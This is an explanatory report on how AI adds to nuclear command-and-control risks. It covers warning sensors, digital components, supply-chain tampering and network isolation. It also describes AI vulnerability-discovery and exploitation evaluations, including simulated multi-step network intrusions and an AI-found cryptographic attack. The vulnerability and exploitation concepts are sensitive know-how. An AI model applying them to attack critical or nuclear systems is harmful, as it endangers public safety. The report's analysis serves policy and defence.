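# How artificial intelligence adds to existing nuclear risks from digital components, connected systems and launch-ready weapons

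## Nuclear command, warning and the AI now used in them

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to the people who would carry them out. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that do this, whether the decision is to use nuclear weapons or to withhold them. Computers entered the field in the 1950s. Newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) are now entering the software around it, reviving an old worry that a machine's mistake, or a person's trust in the machine, could help start a nuclear war.

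Much of that danger is older than AI. Nuclear forces run on digital components, and a chip or a line of code can carry a flaw for years before anyone notices. Russian engineers call a machine's electronic parts its *elementnaya baza* ("element base"). In the wider sense used here, the term also covers firmware (software stored permanently inside a device) and the programs that run on top of it. Nuclear forces are also connected to other systems, and data, malicious code or faults can travel between them. Many warheads sit on missiles that crews can launch within minutes of an order. Analysts have often debated these three conditions separately, though all three exist in the same forces. For each condition, AI could amplify the danger, making a given fault or crisis more likely to end in nuclear use, or merely accelerate it, making the same events happen sooner. AI could also create new dangers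 or reduce some of the old ones.

### From a launch to an order

The American system is the best documented, so a warning is easiest to trace through it. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the system, from satellites to bombers' radio receivers. It also gives the Pentagon's list of the system's functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

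A missile launched from a silo in Russia would reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the heat from its engine within minutes of liftoff. That signal would disappear once the engine stopped, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Detection and tracking are part of situation monitoring, which also covers classified intelligence, reports from field commanders and open sources.

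The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, where officers judge whether the sensors are working properly and whether the track is a real threat. Software does the detecting and tracking. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), human operators still interpret the results. If they believe the warning, it goes to the Pentagon's command centre and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Senior officers and officials confer with the president, who alone can order nuclear use. This decision-making function relies heavily on planning, because a president with only minutes to decide will choose among options that STRATCOM's staff worked out long before.

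Force direction comes next. The order goes out as an Emergency Action Message, a short coded text, to missile silos, bombers and submarines. In the launch centre of a Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, two officers compare the codes with ones they already hold and turn their keys if these match. Command aircraft can send the message if the centres on the ground are destroyed. Force management goes on all year and covers the training, deployment and maintenance that keep crews and weapons able to respond. Cortino and Murphy warn that in a real crisis the functions would be hard to separate as people rushed to reconcile conflicting reports.

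They also describe the "always/never" rule that governs the whole system. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off without that order or by accident. These requirements conflict, since every extra check against an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one. Assessments of any proposed use of AI should ask which requirement it serves. Software can help with "always" by moving orders faster or with "never" by catching false alarms.

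Other countries arrange the chain differently. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all have terminals on a dedicated nuclear command network. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites outside analysts who think a Chinese order would most likely go straight from the top military commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that direct conventional campaigns.

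### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Before treating an alarm as an attack, American warning officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. This practice is called dual phenomenology, and the idea is that whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported them as missiles, but the moon has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches from the United States, but Soviet radars detected no missiles.

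A calculation with invented figures shows why the rule is appealing. Suppose each kind of sensor gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of both giving a false alarm in the same hour is the product of the two chances, which is one in 100 million, or about once in 11,000 years. If one false alarm in a hundred instead comes from a cause that affects both sensors at once, the chance rises to roughly one in a million, or about once in 114 years. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the sensors' independence, and a small shared weakness, which engineers call a common-cause failure, removes most of it. Software that merges the satellite and radar data before any officer sees them separately is an obvious place for such a weakness.

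The rule that a second sensor should confirm an attack warning has limits even without AI. Radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, so the second report comes some minutes after the first, out of a total of less than thirty. That delay matters a great deal to a state that may launch on warning, before any warhead has landed. No law requires a president to wait for the second report. Agreement between sensors also does not help when the fault is in the systems that receive their data. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on NORAD's live displays and looked like a full Soviet attack until officers checked the sensor data directly.

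### Escalation and strategic stability

A false alarm is only one way for a crisis to end in nuclear use. Escalation is deliberate when a leader knowingly chooses it, for instance by using a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war. It is inadvertent when one side intends a limited act but crosses a line that matters more to its opponent than it realised. The standard example is a strike on a radar that seems to belong to the air defences but also serves nuclear warning. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as with a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. A retaliatory strike launched in response to a false alarm fits none of these perfectly, since the leader does intend to launch, but it is best counted as accidental because it begins with a fault rather than an action by the other state.

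These categories matter for AI because each needs a different remedy. Better sensors might prevent an accident, but they will not stop a leader who has decided to escalate, and they may make that leader more confident.

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis, and none feels pressed to build up its forces quickly. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A state that doubts its second strike has a reason to strike early. AI can therefore affect stability even when it is used outside nuclear weapon systems. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* lists several ways this can happen: conventional uses of AI can shorten the time for decisions, an opaque recommendation can push a leader towards acting, and autonomous weapons that can attack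 nuclear forces can make a state doubt its second strike.

Chinese writers have worried for some time that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, summarised by Saalman, argued that AI could be dangerous without destroying deterrence outright. It could make retaliation less credible, for example by helping the United States find and follow mobile missile launchers. The report predicted that leaders facing this threat would feel more pressure to strike first. It also contains the opposite argument, that better reconnaissance gives mutually suspicious governments more reliable information about each other. American analysts have a similar fear. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US weapons laboratories, discussed AI-aided detection of missile submarines and suggested land-based mobile missiles as a possible hedge. Neither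 document shows that anyone can now track a hidden force well enough to disarm it, but the fear exists on both sides and governments take such fears into account in their planning.

### Old automation and new AI

Statements about "AI in nuclear command" are hard to compare because the term covers very different software. The oldest kind is rule-based automation, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alarm when a heat source reaches a set brightness and moves in a set way. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can trace an error back to the rule that caused it. The US Air Force was using such computers to link radars to air-defence centres in the late 1950s, and missile warning still depends on rule-based automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based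 programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation, and it classes these programs as narrow AI. By that definition, nuclear command has used AI for decades. An expert who says so need not disagree with one who wants to keep "AI" out of nuclear command, because they may mean different software.

The Soviet Union took rule-based automation furthest with Perimeter, a 1980s system that Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the General Staff, authority passed to a small crew in a bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

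In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Deep learning, which uses many layers of these numbers, is very good at recognising patterns that nobody could write down as rules, such as an object in an image or a faint acoustic signature. But its behaviour on unfamiliar input is hard to predict. This is a problem for nuclear warning because there has never been a large missile attack to learn from, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

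Language models are deep-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They can summarise reports, write code and draft advice, but may give different answers to the same question. A software agent is usually a language model with access to tools. It breaks a task into steps, runs programs or searches databases, looks at the results and carries on. In 2025, Mishra and Reiner expected that within four or five years groups of agents would be able to generate and compare military courses of action in seconds. Military writers also use "agent" for a machine-learning program that flies an aircraft.

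### What is public, and what is inferred

In the United States, machine learning has come closest to nuclear command in handling sensor data. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which operators previously had to view in separate systems. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Software in development and an announced plan are weaker evidence than a system in daily use, and the software now used for live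 missile warning is largely secret.

STRATCOM has become more open about its plans to use AI. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not directly mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that most adoption still lay ahead. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has talked about decision-support tools and wargaming systems for quickly modelling missions, while insisting that AI will not replace humans in key decisions.

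Language models have a clearer role in the weapons laboratories than in the chain of command. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would give up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models and put one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where the work includes nuclear weapons security. Correll's interest in decision support could lead to commanders using such models, but no public document shows that one, or an agent built on one, is used between a warning and a launch order.

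Sources differ somewhat on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* treats integration as already under way and the necessary safeguards as missing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* stresses how much of the Pentagon's AI effort goes elsewhere, into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with the cybersecurity of NC3 as one nuclear exception. SIPRI (2024) had noted that technical and logistical obstacles could slow adoption in the nuclear field. These accounts are compatible if "nuclear systems" means everything from a warhead laboratory to a bomber's maintenance schedule. Saalman's survey is about that broad, and its evidence of AI is thin for some systems. It found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile, and it treats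 the Minuteman III's guidance as sophisticated navigation that does not learn. Its evidence for AI on the B-52 bomber includes a hardened mobile-network unit, which is primarily communications equipment.

The evidence on China relies much more on inference. Saalman found procurement records and research reports, few of which bear directly on nuclear command. A state aerospace company began work around 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and combining data from several radars. Researchers at an air force academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. A military contract of November 2020 paid for an AI "early warning" platform that looks for cyber attacks, not missiles. The survey describes the DF-26 missile as a precision weapon that AI *would* improve and the DF-27 as a "prime candidate". These are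 reasonable guesses about where engineers would want AI, not evidence that they have used it there. It is not known whether any language model or agent has a role in Chinese nuclear command.

Russia is even harder to assess, and Saalman's survey does not cover it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, so its use of rule-based automation is publicly documented, though the current design is secret. Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that President Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018, would have to cross an ocean with little or no contact, so analysts infer that it must steer itself to a considerable degree. This does not mean it uses machine learning, since submarines and missiles have long navigated by fixed rules. There is no solid public evidence of language models or agents in Russian nuclear command.

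Governments have been more forthcoming about what AI will not do. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration published no review in 2025, but Cotton repeated the promise in March of that year, and nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to that statement. A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China returned to an older, vaguer formula about human control of "relevant weapons systems". The American promise is broader than the joint statement because it covers the information given to the president as well as the president's order. However, an officer could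 satisfy its wording by approving a machine's assessment without any means of checking it.

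## Digital components and the flaws AI can find in them

An officer who approves a machine's assessment is also trusting the chips that run its program, the firmware that starts them and the equipment that technicians plug in to test both. A fault in any of these can change what appears on the officer's screen. These all belong to the element base, which is still small and old in most American warheads but will be much larger in the weapons and command systems now in development. In 2026, AI models became much better at turning flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. The same models can help a system's owners find its flaws before attackers do, and can sometimes prove that a particular kind of flaw is absent.

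### From chips to test equipment

Chips form the lowest layer. Their design cannot be changed after they are made, so an engineer who later finds a flaw can usually only work around it or replace the part. Firmware runs before any other program, including programs that look for intruders, and it often survives when a technician wipes a machine and reinstalls the other software. Above the firmware are the operating system and the programs that do tasks such as tracking a missile or decoding a message. For routine jobs like compressing data, programmers usually use libraries, which are ready-made collections of code that many other products also contain. A flaw in one library can therefore turn up in thousands of unrelated systems.

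Test and maintenance equipment is easy to overlook because it is not part of the weapon. Technicians connect it to the weapon or its components to check that they work, and sometimes to load software. A corrupted tester could damage a working component or pass a faulty one. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), mentions thousands of different testers in the American warhead complex. Many are one of a kind, and their readings are part of the evidence that a weapon is reliable.

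### How far replacement has gone

An analogue circuit represents a quantity, such as the strength of a radar echo, as a voltage that rises and falls with it. Its wiring determines what it does, so no incoming message can change its function. Early digital computers could run different programs, but these were short enough for a few engineers to know thoroughly. Until 2019, one of the US Air Force's systems for sending orders to nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and stored its data on eight-inch floppy disks. A modern replacement is faster and easier to find parts for, but it may contain millions of lines of code from dozens of suppliers, and no single engineer will have read them all.

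The replacement of older parts with digital ones has gone least far inside American warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains the warheads, older types such as the W78 contain little digital technology that is at risk. The B61-12 bomb does have a digital control unit, which manages information and detonation functions, and new warheads due after 2030 may have more electronics of this kind. The factories are already much more digital. NNSA thought there could be hundreds of thousands of computer-controlled systems across its eight sites, from fire suppression to 3D printers for polymer parts, and estimated that about 46,000 were involved in designing and making components at Kansas City alone.

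The American land-based missile, the Minuteman III, entered service in 1970, and the Air Force has renewed its electronics piece by piece since then. Its successor, the Sentinel, is not due until the 2030s.

Britain's missile submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool shared with the United States, so American decisions about the missile's electronics affect both countries. In the 2000s the Royal Navy also gave these submarines a command system based on Microsoft Windows. That system handles sonar and torpedoes and does not fire the nuclear missiles, but it brought ordinary commercial software aboard. Dreadnought-class submarines will replace the current ones from the early 2030s, and Britain is developing a new warhead. The government has published little about the electronics of either.

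President Putin said in December 2023 that 95 per cent of the equipment in Russia's strategic nuclear forces was modern. This figure reflects how recently the equipment was built or upgraded, which is only a rough guide to how digital it is. Better evidence comes from talks between American and Russian experts that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran from 2019 to 2021. According to the resulting NTI report, *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), modernisation in both countries will bring in off-the-shelf technology of the 2020s, most of it digital. The risks are clearest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

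### Faults, flaws and tampering

Components can fail by accident because parts wear out, programmers make mistakes or technicians install things badly. A failed chip at NORAD produced false reports of a Soviet attack in 1980. In October 2010, 50 Minuteman III missiles at a base in Wyoming went offline together for a time. The US Air Force blamed a badly seated circuit card. Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms-control researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, thought that open sources still held no trustworthy explanation, and he compared the incident to the effects of a cyberattack. Outsiders, and sometimes insiders, can find it hard to tell an accidental failure from a cyberattack.

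A component may also contain a flaw that does no harm until somebody exploits it. Suppose a program sets aside room for a message of 100 characters but never checks the length. Ordinary messages are shorter, so nothing goes wrong for twenty years. Then an attacker sends a longer one, and the extra characters overwrite the neighbouring memory with the attacker's own instructions. Accidental failures would be rare and scattered, but an attacker can choose when to trigger the flaw and can do so in every copy of the program at once. This makes a shared component much more dangerous than its failure rate would suggest. If a satellite ground station and a radar both use the faulty program, they are no longer independent in the way that dual phenomenology requires.

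Such flaws are common in weapons. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

In supply-chain tampering, someone deliberately plants a flaw before the equipment reaches its user. This can happen in a chip factory, in a software company's update or on a maintenance bench. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many US agencies used to manage their networks, and compromised several of those agencies through the software. Stefanovich warned in another article that Russia and the United States both buy components from foreign manufacturers, and that these could contain hardware implants, extra circuitry hidden in the part by an intelligence service.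 He could only hope that military and security staff had the skills to detect them. People can also carry tampered equipment or code past security barriers. Kashin (2019), in *Cyberweapons*, describes intelligence agents as a delivery system for malware and gives the example of Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant after an agent inside reportedly planted it.

An implant can do damage even if it doesn't work, because a government that finds one in a single missile has to wonder about the rest. NTI lists this loss of confidence among the main risks of tampering. Allison Bawden, who led the warhead audits, said in an interview for GAO that an attacker could use factory machinery as an indirect way into the stockpile, or merely raise questions about the integrity of components. A state that doubts its weapons may be tempted to build more or use them sooner, or it may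 become more cautious. There is no good evidence on which reaction is more likely.

NNSA had limited ability to judge how exposed it was. In 2022, GAO found that it had not fully implemented any of six basic risk-management practices for its production equipment. For electronics in or touching a warhead, NNSA had done most of what GAO looked for, but it had no strategy for threats specific to them. NNSA requires the seven contractors that run its sites to supervise the cybersecurity of thousands of subcontractors, but three of the seven did not believe their contracts required this. In 2021, criminals stole and published documents from one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, including invoices for NNSA contracts. The company said it had no sign that they had obtained classified information. By May 2023, NNSA had not fully carried out any of GAO's nine recommendations. It kept detailed records of every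 component in its weapons, but had not decided which components counted as information technology and was still developing a realistic model of the threats to them.

These audits assessed management. The auditors did not try to break into a warhead, and they found no sign that anybody else had. Their findings give reason to doubt that NNSA knew how secure its systems were, but not to think that the weapons were insecure.

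### The case for old and incompatible equipment

Stefanovich wrote in the late 2010s that the old-fashioned storage devices in Russian and US nuclear forces, which people in both countries like to mock, may be among the best protections against cyberattack. To alter an eight-inch floppy disk, an attacker has to reach the disk and have a machine that can write to it. He also suggested that states could reduce the danger by using only hardware and software that they had developed themselves and that did not follow international standards. Malware written for ordinary computers would not run on such equipment. A state that really made all of its own components would also not have to worry about foreign factories.

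The argument is good for simple devices with a single job, but it weakens as the equipment gets older or more complicated. The owner runs out of spare parts and of people who understand the equipment. When engineers can no longer repair a machine properly, accidental faults become more likely, so the protection against attack comes with lower reliability. In terms of the always/never rule, old equipment may make an unauthorised launch harder but also make an authorised order less certain to get through.

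Incompatible equipment is also less thoroughly checked for flaws. Thousands of outsiders examine a widely used operating system and find and report many of its flaws, whereas a home-made system is examined only by its own developers and any interested spies. The state must also pay for a complete industry to supply a few customers. Russia has had strong military reasons to build such an industry for decades but, by Stefanovich's own account, still bought foreign parts. Unusual equipment also offers little protection against an insider, who can learn how it works.

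### Mythos and the search for flaws

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

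Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. For example, an attacker might find that a program fails to check the length of a message, but would then have to work out exactly what message would give them control. The second step is often harder. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and came to different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

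It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at discovering flaws. After it appeared, the number of serious flaws disclosed by twenty-one organisations, including companies in Project Glasswing, was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same ones if anyone had paid for the search, and one start-up reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. The best counter-example to a large advantage in discovery is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview added one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay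 in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. These improvements matter because people have to check what the model reports.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026). It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the bottleneck. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports that early users got the most from such models when skilled people directed them and checked their output.

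Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. The hardest exercise in its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute drew no conclusion about whether it could break into a well-defended system.

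### A broken signature scheme

Mythos Preview has also found a flaw in the mathematics that secure software relies on. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. For example, devices use signatures to decide whether to accept new firmware, so a forged signature could let an attacker tamper with a device. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even a future quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

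The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys, which roughly halved their effective strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Larger keys still could not be broken in practice, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. According to the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

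No operational system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it, and public competitions are meant to find such weaknesses early. A second result from the same project, a faster attack on the widely used AES cipher, works only on a weakened version with seven of its ten rounds, and is impractical even there. Anthropic also says, more worryingly, that many ciphers in use today have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find. A secret national cipher of the sort Stefanovich's advice would favour has the same problem if only a small group of people has ever tried to break it. A state would be safer using a well-tested public cipher inside unusual hardware than inventing both.

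### What does not carry over to nuclear equipment

None of this evidence comes from nuclear systems. Mythos Preview mostly worked on code it could read, and in the main exploitation tests it also received a description of the flaw. Somebody attacking a missile's guidance computer would normally have neither the code nor the description.

An attacker also needs a copy of the target to test on, because AI models find exploits largely by trial and error: they try an input, watch what the program does and try again. Anthropic's researchers could be confident in their attack on HAWK because they could run it from start to finish. They could not do that with the AES result, and two of them needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. An attacker cannot buy a second copy of a one-of-a-kind warhead tester to experiment on, and an attack that has never run on the real equipment may fail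 or be detected the first time someone uses it. If the equipment is isolated from outside networks, the attacker must also find a way to deliver the attack.

These protections are weaker for anything that a nuclear force buys ready-made. An attacker can obtain the same processor, operating system or library and practise on it for as long as necessary. Factory machinery is therefore probably more exposed than warheads, and AI has been improving at attacks on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. Epoch AI's review reports that the released version later succeeded in three out of ten attempts. Secrecy can also fail if a supplier with poor security loses the designs an attacker would need.

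Where secrecy holds, a weapons laboratory has code, drawings and real hardware to test on that its opponents lack. If it can also run a capable model on its own classified computers, as Los Alamos has arranged to do, it can search for flaws under much better conditions than any attacker, though it still has to fix the flaws it finds.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Testing can show that a program has a flaw but can almost never show that it has none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every input. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that this used to be far too expensive for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries.

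The researchers began with existing tests that feed a software library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. From each test they derived a general statement that the program will finish without crashing or misusing its memory on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 100 million digits. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate program, the Rocq Prover, checked every step. Users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker rejects the proof if Claude makes a mistake.

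The work also uncovered flaws that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that there were hundreds of these flaws and that Claude prepared fixes for them. Each proof covers the compiled program, which is what a processor runs, so it would also catch errors introduced when the programmer's code was compiled.

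A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs cover 239 ways into the libraries and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, because of a manufacturing fault or a hidden implant, the guarantee no longer applies. A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as NORAD's displays did in the 1979 false alarm. A proof that they could never crash would not have prevented that alarm. Engineers can prove stronger statements if someone first writes down precisely what the program should do. Claude proved such a statement for a data-compression program in Linux that has a clear published standard.

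Some software in nuclear systems is well suited to formal verification. The software that compares a launch code with a stored one, for example, is presumably small, rarely changes and has a job that engineers can define exactly. Formal verification would do much less for a program that decides whether a cluster of radar tracks is an attack, because that job has no exact definition. There is no public sign yet that any nuclear-armed state has used AI-written proofs in its command systems.

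### Faster patches and the outages of November 2026

For most software, the practical defence is still to find flaws and issue corrections, called patches, and this has also become faster. In an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing for some time.

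Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old version of the software with the new one, see what changed and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Owners of nuclear systems that use commercial components are at a disadvantage because they cannot responsibly install new software on a launch system without testing it at length, and the flaw is public knowledge while they test.

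Patching flaws in a hurry carries its own risks. On 17 November 2026 an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went down. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the patching of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to uncover the flaws in October, and organisations had rushed to patch them. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards, and that this had happened at the NSA. Both accounts may be true, since patching is a normal part of maintenance.

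The NSA failure was one of several that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft across the United States for more than four hours. Apple blamed a later outage on an internal update. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

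Only the NSA outage has a public connection to flaws that AI had found, and that connection rests on Clayton's statement. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a more general warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, instead blames decades of neglect and underinvestment. The two explanations are compatible, because old and neglected systems are the most likely to break when someone changes them in a hurry. They are also a reason against keeping old equipment just because it is old.

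If a nuclear command network failed to restart after an update, commanders could be unable to receive a warning or send an order. The failure would not launch a weapon, but in a crisis commanders might not know at first whether a bad patch or an attack had caused it. Operators can limit the damage by updating a main system and its backup at different times, so that a faulty patch disables only one of them. However, the system updated second then has to run for some weeks with a flaw that attackers may already know about.

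## Connections between nuclear systems and wider infrastructure

Connectivity is any path by which data, code or faults can pass between nuclear systems and other systems. Even an isolated command system has some connectivity, because patches have to come in from outside. Connectivity does not depend on how digital the equipment is. A launch computer that loads its programs from floppy disks is digital, but nobody can reach it from another continent. Analogue equipment, meanwhile, can be highly connected. For example, in November 1961, US Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with NORAD and with the warning radar in Greenland at the same moment. Officers feared an attack. Engineers had meant the lines to be independent, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

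A government can buy digital equipment without connecting it to other systems. In late 2016 Werner Dahm, who chaired the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, said that future nuclear weapon systems would be "network-connected" and "cyber-enabled". VICE News put the remark to nearly a dozen independent experts for *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* (2017), and all of them found it troubling. A Pentagon report of February 2017 likewise advised against making new nuclear weapons "networked by default".

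### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or to any computer that is online. VICE News describes the American missile-launch system as air-gapped, with hardened underground cables connecting the missiles to their launch centres. Outsiders cannot probe such a system remotely, and if they get malware into it, they will struggle to control the malware or get stolen data out. Acton (2020) considers the networks used in nuclear operations almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but adds that technical experts broadly agree perfect network security is impossible.

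Malicious code, such as Stuxnet in Iran, can still reach isolated systems through the testers and laptops that technicians plug in, the updates they install and the parts they fit from outside suppliers. Minuteman silos also have backup radio antennas, which let an aircraft send the launch command if an attack cuts the cables but also give outside data a way in. Warning systems are even harder to isolate because they must take in data from elsewhere. Engineers can install hardware that lets information out of a network and nothing in, but a warning centre has to receive information. It can check that a message came from the right radar and that nobody altered it on the way, but those checks do not show whether the object on the radar was a missile.

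*Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a 2017 article carried by Gulf News, reports that the Pentagon found a firewall breach in the mid-1990s that could have let hackers take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would never accept an unexpected launch order without verifying it through a second source. The article is by Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, and his account rests on interviews with military officials. If it is right, the Navy responded to a previously unknown weakness with a new rule for submarine crews as well as better security.

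### Where nuclear and conventional systems meet

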